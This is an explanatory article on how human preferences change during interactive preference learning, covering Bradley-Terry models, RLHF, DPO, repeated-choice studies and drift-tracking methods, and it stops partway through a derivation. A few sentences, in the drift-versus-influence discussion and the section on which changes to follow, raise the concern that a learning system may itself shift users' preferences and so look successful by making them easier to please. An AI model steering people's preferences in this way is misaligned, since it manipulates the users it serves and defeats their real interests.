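# Changing human preferences in interactive preference learning: models and validation

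## Learning preferences from people, and the assumption that they stay fixed

Interactive preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system repeatedly asks or observes a person, updates its estimate of what that person prefers, and acts on the estimate. It suits problems whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to write down, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer. Most methods assume that the person's preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. This assumption does little harm in an experiment that lasts an hour, but personal assistants run for much longer. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) observe that people now talk with the same assistant for months, and that their preferences change in that time as their lives do.

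### Asking, updating and acting

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a user called Kate and an assistant that fetches her drinks. On the first day the assistant has no record of Kate's tastes, so it asks what she likes, stores the answer (Coke) and brings her one. On the second day Kate is sleepy. The assistant brings Coke again, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. It stores the correction. On the third day it brings tea based on the stored correction, but Kate now wants coffee.

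Every day involves some elicitation, or gathering evidence of a person's preferences through questions, comparisons, ratings or observed choices. The two mistakes have different causes. On the second day the assistant had too little information, since Kate may always have liked tea when sleepy. On the third day its information was out of date, and nothing in its memory marked the entry as old. Liang and colleagues describe an agent in that state as "confidently wrong".

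Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the loop for simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and normally a programmer writes the rule that hands out the reward. Here the rule came from people, through three processes that ran side by side:

1. The agent acted, and adjusted its behaviour to raise the reward that a neural network predicted.
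2. The system picked pairs of short video clips of that behaviour and sent them to a person, who said which clip was better.
3. The neural network adjusted its predictions to fit "the comparisons collected from the human so far".

The kind of question used in the second step is called a pairwise comparison. The network in the third step is a reward model, a learned function that scores outcomes by predicting how much people will prefer them. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

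They also ran the loop with a program in place of the person. For each comparison, the program picked the clip that earned more reward in the underlying task. This was an early simulated user, meaning a stand-in for a person. Simulated users can be anything from a scoring rule with added noise to a language model playing a described individual. On the robot tasks, people's answers were usually somewhat less useful than the program's, and at worst about half as efficient.

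### From choices to scores

People do not answer comparisons with perfect consistency. Kate may prefer tea to coffee and still pick coffee now and then. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, allows for this by giving each option a score and turning the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

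Here $r(A)$ is the score of option A, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that the person chooses A over B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. With a difference of 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten points to every drink's score would not change the predictions. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because real raters make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is far better.

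Fitting the model means working backwards from choices to scores. The learner looks for the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

where the sum runs over all the answers. For a single pair of options the solution is simple. If a share $p$ of the answers favours A, the fitted difference is $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, so 73 choices of tea in 100 give a difference of about 1. Twenty answers would leave a standard error of about 0.5 on that figure, and a hundred answers about 0.23. This is the practical case for keeping every answer a person has ever given.

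### The same idea in language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Then they collect human preferences between its responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, in which it mostly shapes style and other qualities that people find hard to quantify.

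The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a copy from before this step. The second term measures how far the two have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without that price the model could wander off to responses on which the reward model is no longer accurate.

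Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution: multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Rearranged, the solution expresses the score through the probabilities, as $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from another's. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

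$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

with $y_w$ for the response the person chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the language model's own probabilities in place of scores. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

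### Where the assumption enters

None of these formulas includes time. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, and the loss gives an answer from last year the same weight as one from this morning, so a single function has to fit them all. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) explain that RLHF and DPO both inherit the assumption of unchanging preferences from the Bradley-Terry model. Any real change during data collection then looks like label noise, as though people had made more mistakes. Their alternative adds time as a third input to the score and weights recent answers more heavily.

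A change in preference is easy to mistake for noise because the model already allows for some contradictory answers. If tea leads by one point, coffee should still win 27 of every 100 comparisons. When Kate starts choosing coffee more often, her first few surprising answers are well within that number, and the totals don't record the order of her answers.

Christiano and colleagues did plan for changes in the agent's behaviour and in the reward estimate. As an agent improves, it produces behaviour that no rater has yet seen, and when they gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, for instance, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any. They also favoured learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward estimate. However, their method assumes that the rater's preferences stay fixed. That was reasonable for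 the backflip, since hardly anyone's idea of a good backflip changes within an hour.

Critics object to assuming that preferences stay fixed when a system interacts with someone over a longer period. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that existing techniques model people with a "single, static reward function", although preferences change and the system itself may change them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) extends the criticism to all methods derived from reward learning, including DPO, and lists learning, reflection and the transformation of values among the causes of change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences during the interaction, so they may have no settled preference when the system asks its first question.

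### What pooling the answers does

A small calculation shows the problem with assuming that preferences stay fixed. Suppose Kate compares tea with coffee many times over a year. She prefers tea by one point in the first half of her answers and coffee by one point in the second half.

| Answers | True difference (tea minus coffee) | Kate chooses tea | Kate chooses coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | 73% | 27% |
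| Second half | −1 | 27% | 73% |
| All together | none holds throughout | 50% | 50% |

The pooled share is 50%, so the fitted difference is $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and the learner infers that Kate is indifferent. But she had a preference in each half, and today she chooses coffee 73% of the time. Collecting more answers in the same proportions makes the learner more confident in this wrong estimate, because the standard error falls from 0.2 at 100 answers to 0.02 at 10,000.

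DPO gives the same result. If the two options were two responses to a prompt, the loss would be lowest when the trained model gave them the same relative odds as the reference model, as if Kate had expressed no view. If DPO had been fitted only to her current preference, with $\beta = 0.1$, it would have multiplied the odds of the response she now prefers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

An even split is a mild case. If 90% of the answers date from before the change, the pooled share for tea is 68% and the fitted difference is 0.78 in favour of tea, so the assistant keeps serving tea to someone who now prefers coffee. If the old and new preferences are equally strong, it would take about 500 new answers to offset 500 old ones and bring the two drinks level.

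*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result that covers this case. It studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, and gives the date of a comparison as one example. Given unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the average probability that people choose an option over each of the others. Kate's answers from before and after the change are therefore combined as if they came from two different raters.

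With three drinks, the averaging can rank the wrong one first. Suppose Kate scores tea 2, cocoa 1.5 and coffee 0 before the change, and tea 0, cocoa 1.5 and coffee 2 after it. In the pooled answers, tea and coffee tie, and Kate picks cocoa over either one about 60% of the time. The learner therefore ranks cocoa first, although it was never her favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a spread of possible scores for each option instead of a single number, which can reveal that some context is missing. A wide spread would still not show which score holds now.

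Assistants that keep written notes instead of fitted scores can also get stuck on old preferences. Liang and colleagues tested one that could ask questions before acting but could not learn from corrections afterwards. Once its memory held a confident note, it rarely asked again. After its users' preferences changed, it succeeded in 35.7% of household test tasks, against 44.8% for an assistant with no memory. In online shopping, however, the same design beat the one without memory by 56.0% to 27.0%, so old notes are not always worse than none. Li and colleagues gave 25 leading language models a six-month conversation history and then asked them five-option questions. The best model answered 52.8% correctly. Where a preference had changed, every model chose the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options.

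A learner that doesn't assume fixed preferences has to track them as they change. If it discards old answers too quickly, it has too few left to separate a preference from noise. If it keeps them too long, it goes on giving Kate tea after her preference has changed. Researchers also need a way to check that a method can track the preferences of real people. Son and colleagues simulated change by switching the source of the preference labels partway through a dataset or shifting it gradually, and Liang and colleagues gave language models a second persona to play. Li and colleagues set the rate of change from a study of 160 people, but generated the users and their conversations. In all three cases the researchers knew the true preference at every moment because they had specified it. With a real person, they would have to infer both what she wants and whether it has changed from her answers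 alone.

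## What counts as a preference change, and how much change has been measured

Suppose an assistant asks Kate to choose between tea (A) and coffee (B) eight times in a month, and she picks each drink four times. She looks indifferent from the totals alone, but the order of her answers may suggest something else. If she answers AAAABBBB, she seems to have switched to coffee. If she answers ABABABAB, she seems unable to make up her mind. Either reading could be wrong, because answers differ over time for many reasons, and only some of them involve a change in what the person wants.

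A preference change is a lasting difference in what a person would choose between the same options, whatever its cause. This excludes temporary effects of mood, and choices that differ because an option has changed, such as when a café starts buying better coffee beans. Response instability means only that a person answers the same question differently at different times, which can happen without a preference change. A preference can also change without a noticeable difference in the person's answers. If Kate's preference for tea over coffee shrinks from three points to one on the Bradley-Terry scale, she still picks tea 73% of the time, so a short run of answers may not reveal the change.

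### Why one person's answers differ

Random error covers misread questions, misclicks and the ordinary variation in a person's choices that the Bradley-Terry model allows for. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found likely cases in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. One rater scored a response that merely repeated the prompt, giving it 47 points on one occasion and 1 point on another. The 1 is a reasonable score for such a response, and the 47 probably came from careless reading.

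Fatigue differs from random error because it pushes answers in a consistent direction. Late in a long session, people may stop weighing all the features and decide based only on the one they care about most. After a night's sleep they weigh all the features again, so the preference itself has not changed.

Preference construction means forming a preference while answering a question, rather than reporting one that was already settled. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people do not have a complete ranking of their options and instead build an answer from whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. This explains why people can choose one option over another and then rate the rejected one higher, or respond differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate". In PRISM, one person gave both 87 points and 54 points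 to the same neutral response to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The response could seem balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration came to mind first.

Sometimes a person has no opinion on a matter and no basis for forming one. Survey researchers call the resulting answer a non-attitude. One PRISM rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart, and judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. Because they selected the cases for this inconsistency, these shares do not describe ratings in general.

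People may also fail to notice when a preference attributed to them is not the one they expressed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their selection. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised the rejected response for details that appeared only there. The results suggest that a preference between two unfamiliar texts can be very weak, but the experiment took place in one sitting, so it did not measure change over time.

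People need experience to learn their own tastes. Someone who has rarely drunk coffee may need several cups to find out whether she likes it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, cite 1999 work by Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely for the idea that people may start with complicated ways of deciding and simplify them as they make more choices. Preferences that form this way could last, but the title of a 2008 paper by On Amir and Jonathan Levav refers to "the instability of preferences learned in context". Kate might learn a routine for one menu, such as taking the cheaper hot drink, that doesn't predict what she will order from another. If her choices shift permanently, the shift counts as a preference change, even if she would describe it as discovering what she had liked all along.

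Reflection and new information can also permanently change choices. Suppose Kate reads that afternoon coffee disturbs sleep, and goes back to tea. She values sleep as much as before, but her belief about coffee has changed, and she will probably keep choosing tea. An assistant that only serves drinks can ignore whether her belief or her taste changed, but one that also buys her chocolate cannot, because the belief also applies to chocolate, which contains caffeine.

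In pooled data, a change in the mix of respondents can look like a change in preferences. If tea drinkers answer most of the questions in January and coffee drinkers answer most in June, the average shifts even though nobody's preferences have changed. Following the same people over time avoids this problem if those who drop out resemble those who stay.

Preference changes also differ in their origin. Drift is change caused by something outside the learning system, while influence is change the system causes, measured against what would have happened without it. Kate's change is drift if she learned about coffee and sleep from a newspaper, but influence if she learned about them from the assistant, even if she reflected in the same way. Questions can also influence people, because answering them is a form of practice.

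### What the order of answers can reveal

Four As and four Bs can appear in 70 orders. If Kate were indifferent and answered each question independently, all 70 would be equally likely, and on average four of the seven neighbouring pairs of answers would differ. In AAAABBBB only one pair differs, and in ABABABAB all seven do, so neither looks like typical random error. Perfect alternation suggests a regular pattern in the questioning. Kate would produce it, for example, if the assistant swapped the two drinks on the screen each time and she always tapped the one on the left.

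The sequence AAAABBBB is about 21 times as likely if Kate's preference changed halfway through as if she was indifferent throughout. If she was indifferent, she would produce any particular sequence of eight answers with probability 1/256, or 0.4%. If she preferred tea by one point for the first four answers and coffee by one point for the next four, she would produce AAAABBBB with probability $0.73^8$, or about 8%. The sequence ABABABAB is 2.6 times as likely if she was indifferent as if her preference changed in this way.

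The ratio of 21 applies only if the researcher knew in advance when the preference would change and in which direction. If the change could fall between any two answers and go either way, the ratio drops to about 3. Anyone who searches hundreds of sequences will also find some clean switches that arose by chance.

Even when a switch certainly happened, its cause may be unclear. If Kate gave all eight answers in one evening, she may have grown tired after the fourth. She may equally have thought about the question properly for the first time, read something, or taken a hint from the assistant. All of these produce the same eight letters, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the sequence.

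| Cause | Has the preference changed? | Evidence that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | No | Answers differ as much within an hour as across weeks |
| Fatigue | No | The earlier answers return after rest |
| Preference construction | None was settled | Answers follow the wording, the layout or the other options on offer |
| Learning one's own tastes | Yes, if it lasts | Changes come early and become rarer with experience |
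| Reflection or new information | Yes, if it lasts | The change follows the thought or the news, and related choices move too |
| Changed mix of respondents | No | The average moves while each person's answers stay the same |
| Influence | Yes, if it lasts | Similar people who did not use the system changed less, or differently |

### Repeating the same choices over days

Two studies by overlapping teams at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University repeatedly asked people the same questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney when only one is available. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 comparisons in each. They repeated six comparisons in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.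 After exclusions, 19 people remained in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

In the second experiment, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy comparisons and 86–88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct themselves in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the inconsistency. They were less consistent when the two patients were nearly equal by their own apparent priorities. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which doesn't fit careless clicking.

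Boerstler and colleagues then looked for changes in how people decided. They trained a separate model on each session's answers and used it to predict the outcome of every possible comparison. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of comparisons, while models of different people agreed on about 74%. To find out how much of this disagreement came from the method, they also fitted models to answers produced by applying a fixed list of priorities to the same questions without error. These models agreed on only about 88% of comparisons, because sixty answers are too few to identify even a perfectly consistent rule.

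Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 80% and 88% as evidence that people changed how they decide. That conclusion needs more support, because a person whose priorities never change would also fall short of 88% if they answered close calls inconsistently.

Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart, and all five took a little over eight days. The patients now differed on up to eight features, including dependants, years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session again had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. Of these six, two had a clear favourite, two had two features favouring each patient, and two had four features favouring each.

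The first measure, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated comparison that match the answer they gave most often:

$$\text{RS} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their most frequent answer}}{\text{times they saw the comparison}}$$

Someone who chose patient A in eight of ten presentations has a response stability of 80%. (One sentence in the paper describes the measure as the share of answers that deviate, but the formula and its range of 0.5 to 1 rule that out.) On average, participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, and least often when there was a clear favourite. By comparison, a participant who answered by coin flip would appear to change about 34% of answers over six presentations and 38% over ten. These figures are below 50% because one side usually comes up more often by chance.

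These rates could all occur without anyone's preference changing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with a fixed preference of 1.4 points gives the less usual answer 20% of the time, and a person with a fixed preference of 2.75 points does so 6% of the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise, because it was higher for difficult comparisons, for people who weighed more features and, modestly, for people who took longer. But their analysis defines difficult comparisons as those where the two patients' scores are close, and a fixed but noisy preference also produces the most reversals in those comparisons.

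Repeats within a session could help settle this. Sessions averaged 22 minutes, and few people revise their values that quickly, so these repeats would give an estimate of short-term error to compare with the differences between sessions. The reported figures combine repeats within and between sessions, but Keswani and colleagues have published their data, so others could separate the two.

The second measure, model stability, compares ways of deciding instead of single answers. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session, had two sessions' models predict the same 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected their agreement for chance:

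$$\text{MS} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability fell as the time between two sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The paper's text calls the correlation positive at one point, but the coefficient is negative and the figure's caption describes a decline.) The correlation is weak, but it is better evidence of real change than the 6–20% figure, because steady random error would not make sessions differ more as the time between them grew. Growing practice or boredom with the task could still produce the decline.

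Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Few features mattered at first, and fewer later |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | More features mattered at first, and fewer later |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Many features mattered throughout, with little change |
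| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Many features mattered throughout, and their importance shifted a great deal |

People with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This could be the simplification that Hoeffler and Ariely describe, or fatigue. The grouping is rough because it used model stability summed over consecutive sessions, and the printed formula doesn't correct for people who attended fewer sessions.

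Instability made people harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of the answers, using the Bradley-Terry model, and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for people with unstable answers and unstable models than for people who were stable on both measures. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 0.05. These gaps are not evidence that preferences changed, since random answers are also hard to predict.

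Keswani and colleagues tested for change more directly by training a network on a single session and testing it on later ones. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error grew with the number of questions since training when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. When it was trained on the second, the trend fell just short of statistical significance. The growth was slow. For training on the first session, their regression implies that the error rose by less than one percentage point each time the number of questions doubled.

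### Retests outside the kidney studies

Choices about organ transplants may be unusually hard, and most assistants learn from comparisons between AI responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them, retested comparisons of this kind. After three days, ten participants again judged the same pairs of responses to their own past queries, without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The remaining 32% of comparisons may include cases in which someone now judged the two responses about the same, so this figure is not a rate of reversals.

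The 68% retest agreement and the 80–94% response stability in the kidney study are different measures. If a person gives the usual answer with probability $s$, two independent answers match with probability $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, which is 68% when $s = 0.8$. The retest result therefore corresponds to a response stability of about 80%, at the low end of the kidney results. With only ten people, the similarity between the two results should not be given much weight.

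Other measurements are similar in size. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges, each pair rated by a single person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of the pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which 8–20% of participants reversed their verdict on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

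### General statements after two years

Over a much longer period, people's general wishes appear steadier. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the 1,500 PRISM participants about two years later. In 2023 each had written a few sentences on how an AI system should behave. When shown this text and asked whether it still reflected their preferences, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3% in the meantime, so many of them had gained a lot of experience and still endorsed what they had written.

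Yet 46.8% took up an offer to edit the text. Since the two percentages add up to more than 100, at least 39% of the participants must have both endorsed their statement and changed it. Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small. They averaged 121 single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions, about the length of a sentence, in a text two to five sentences long. A character count is a poor guide to meaning, because adding the word "not" takes only four characters, including the space. When the researchers sorted the wishes in the old and new texts by topic, only the wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people.

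This result is compatible with the wavering in the kidney studies. A general statement can stay true while the choices under it change. "I like a hot drink in the morning" describes Kate before and after she switches from tea to coffee. General statements also leave out trade-offs. Someone can want an assistant to be honest and kind for years and still waver between a blunter reply and a gentler one. The response formats also differ. A person can agree with an old statement while having reservations about part of it, but in a forced choice between two patients who seem almost equal, a slight shift can change the answer.

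The design of the follow-up may also have inflated the 92.0%. Participants chose whether to return, and those who had changed their minds about AI or lost interest in it may have been less likely to do so. More importantly, participants saw their old statement before judging it. Agreeing takes less effort than rewriting, and people like to appear consistent. In Wu's experiment, most people accepted a choice as their own even when it was the opposite of the one they had just made. A statement they really had written should be even easier to accept. Asking participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one would have been a harder test.

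### Which changes a system should follow

Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system that detects a preference change should align with the earlier preference, the later one, neither, or some combination. They distinguish legitimate changes, such as those caused by experience and reflection, from morally arbitrary ones, such as those caused by tiredness or a lapse of attention. A system should follow the legitimate changes and ignore the arbitrary ones.

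One reason to favor the later preference is that it belongs to the person who will live with the result. If Kate has learned her own tastes, her recent answers are also better informed than her early ones. The kidney participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a system would serve them best by using their last session. But when answers differ only because of noise, following the latest one makes a system less accurate. If Kate has a fixed preference for tea and chooses it 73% of the time, an assistant that always brings tea will match her choice 73% of the time, while one that brings whatever she chose last will match it only 61% of the time.

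The case for using the earlier preference depends on why the preference changed. The same participants may simply have been tired, and Keswani and colleagues note that one could then argue for the preferences people had while they were still considering all the information. There is also reason to favor the earlier preference when the system caused the change, because a system that then treats the new preference as its target can appear successful by making people easier to please. But a preference deserves no special weight just for being earlier, since it may have been a guess, as Kate's first answer about coffee may have been.

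A third view gives priority to the preference a person would endorse on reflection, whichever came first. Keswani and colleagues expect people to trust a system more if it follows the preference they consider right. Where participants keep weighing many features and contradicting themselves, the researchers suggest showing them the contradictions so they can decide whether a change was a mistake. They also recommend collecting people's reasons, because choices alone do not show why someone's preference changed.

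The reasons people give are not always reliable evidence, though. Wu's participants fluently explained choices they had never made, and these explanations did not differ in length or timing from those for real choices. Reflection can also create the preference it was meant to uncover, particularly in someone who had no prior view. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight answers that come from non-attitudes, since these answers have no preference behind them. Someone also has to decide how much reflection is enough, which gives the system's designer a say in what the person is taken to want.

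The disagreement matters because legitimate change and random error call for different methods. Giving more weight to recent answers, as Son and colleagues do, suits legitimate change. Keswani and colleagues recommend methods that tolerate noisy labels for random error. Using either method on the wrong kind of person makes the estimate worse, and Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone are rarely enough to distinguish the two kinds of people.

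How much such wavering matters depends on the stakes. Boerstler and colleagues contrast the kidney decision with the choice between a candy bar and a piece of fruit, where changing one's answer from day to day does little harm. An assistant that brings Kate the wrong drink can fetch another, so it can follow her latest answer even if that is sometimes wrong. For a rule that allocates organs, Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same people the same difficult questions on several occasions before relying on the answers. They also note that someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose one today and the other tomorrow without any change of preference, though the outcome still matters to the patients.

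## Learning from preferences that drift for outside reasons

Kate takes a job that starts at six in the morning, and within a few weeks she prefers coffee to tea. The assistant learning her preferences did not cause this change, so it counts as drift. To keep up with her, the assistant has to rely less on her old answers, which makes its estimate noisier. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how her preference changes over time.

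### Windows, discounts, restarts and random walks

The simplest method is a sliding window, in which the learner fits its scores to the last $w$ answers and ignores the rest. Suppose Kate preferred tea by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale until 20 answers ago, and has preferred coffee by one point since. A window of 20 contains only new answers, but its estimate has a standard error of about 0.5. A window of 50 is less noisy, but 30 of its answers are old, so the learner still favours tea by 0.19 points. Windows suit preferences that switch abruptly and then stay stable for much longer than the window.

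Exponential discounting keeps every answer but multiplies its weight by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, at each time step. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an answer loses half its weight in 13 to 14 steps, and an answer from 40 steps ago has 13% of the weight of a new one. This suits preferences that change gradually, since answers then become more out of date with age. It is less suitable after an abrupt switch, because answers from before the switch keep some influence for a while.

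A learner can also keep all past answers until it detects a change, then discard them and start again. One common test uses a running total that rises by one whenever Kate picks coffee and falls by one whenever she picks tea, but never drops below zero. While she prefers tea, the total stays low. Once she prefers coffee, it climbs, and the learner restarts when it reaches a threshold. If she switches from favoring tea by one point to favoring coffee by one point, a threshold of 5 catches the switch after about 10 answers on average and gives a false alarm about once in 490 answers. A threshold of 3 needs only about 5 answers but gives a false alarm about once in 59. Restarts suit large, rare changes. A slow drift sets off the alarm late, and a run of careless answers can set it off when her preference hasn't changed.

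A random-walk model describes the movement itself. Each score equals its previous value plus a small random step:

$$r_t(A) = r_{t-1}(A) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2)$$

The learner tracks the current score and its uncertainty. The higher the uncertainty, the more a new answer moves the estimate. If Kate gives no answers for a month, the uncertainty grows, whereas discounting alone leaves the fitted scores unchanged. The model suits preferences that wander continuously in no particular direction. When answers arrive at regular intervals, the weights on past answers soon become nearly exponential. By a standard approximation, $\gamma = 0.95$ is the right rate of forgetting when the difference between two drinks' scores changes in random steps of about 0.1 points per answer, and so wanders by about one point over a hundred answers.

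Researchers know little about which of these patterns real people follow, but the human data behind HorizonBench offer a hint. Li and colleagues asked 160 people to list six preferences that a planned new experience might affect, and to rate them before the experience and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. This kind of change comes in bursts and affects several related preferences at once, which suits restarting those preferences better than steadily forgetting everything. However, the count is not corrected for the ordinary instability of people's ratings, so some of the bursts may be noise.

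### Regret when the best option moves

Research on bandit problems can be used to measure how much a learner loses by falling behind changing preferences. In a duelling bandit, the learner has $K$ options and $T$ rounds. Each round it offers two options and sees only which one wins. In the non-stationary version, the chances of winning can change from round to round. If $P_t(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ beats $b$ in round $t$, then $\delta_t(a,b) = P_t(a,b) - \tfrac{1}{2}$ measures how strongly the person prefers $a$ to $b$. Analyses usually assume that each round has a Condorcet winner $a_t^*$, an option that beats each of the others with probability greater than $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

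Regret adds up how much worse the offered options were than the best one. *ANACONDA* (2022), a paper on this problem, explains why the comparison has to move with the preference. Suppose Kate prefers tea by one point for 500 rounds and coffee by one point for the next 500, and the learner offers only tea throughout. Compared with offering only coffee, it gains in the first half exactly what it loses in the second, so its regret is zero. Yet it served the wrong drink half the time. Dynamic regret compares each round with the best option in that round:

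$$\mathrm{DR}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\delta_t(a_t^*, a_t) + \delta_t(a_t^*, b_t)}{2}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the two options on offer. By this measure the tea-only learner loses 0.23 in each of the last 500 rounds, or about 115 in total.

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, give an algorithm whose dynamic regret grows no faster than

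$$\tilde{O}\big(\sqrt{SKT}\big)$$

where $S$ is the number of effective switches in the preferences, and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The form of the bound makes sense if one imagines restarting after every switch. A stretch of $T/S$ rounds with fixed preferences costs about $\sqrt{KT/S}$, and $S$ such stretches cost $\sqrt{SKT}$. For preferences that change continuously they prove a second bound, $\tilde{O}(V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3})$, where $V_T$ measures the total variation instead of counting switches.

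With ten options, 10,000 rounds and four switches, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is about 630, or 0.06 per round. With a hundred switches it is about 3,200, or 0.32 per round, close to the maximum loss of 0.5. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, but they show that tracking is worthwhile only if the person's preferences stay the same long enough for the learner to find the new favourite.

### Discounting inside direct preference optimisation

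A bandit learner chooses its questions as it goes. Developers of language models more often have a fixed set of dated comparisons and want a model that suits people now. Son and colleagues adapt DPO to this case and call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). They begin with a Bradley-Terry model in which the score depends on time:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,t) - r(x,y',t)\big)$$

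They do not try to reconstruct the score at every past moment. They estimate only the score at the present time $T$, and treat older answers as poorer evidence about it. The substitution that turns a reward model into DPO works as before, because it concerns a single moment. The loss is therefore the DPO loss with one extra factor:

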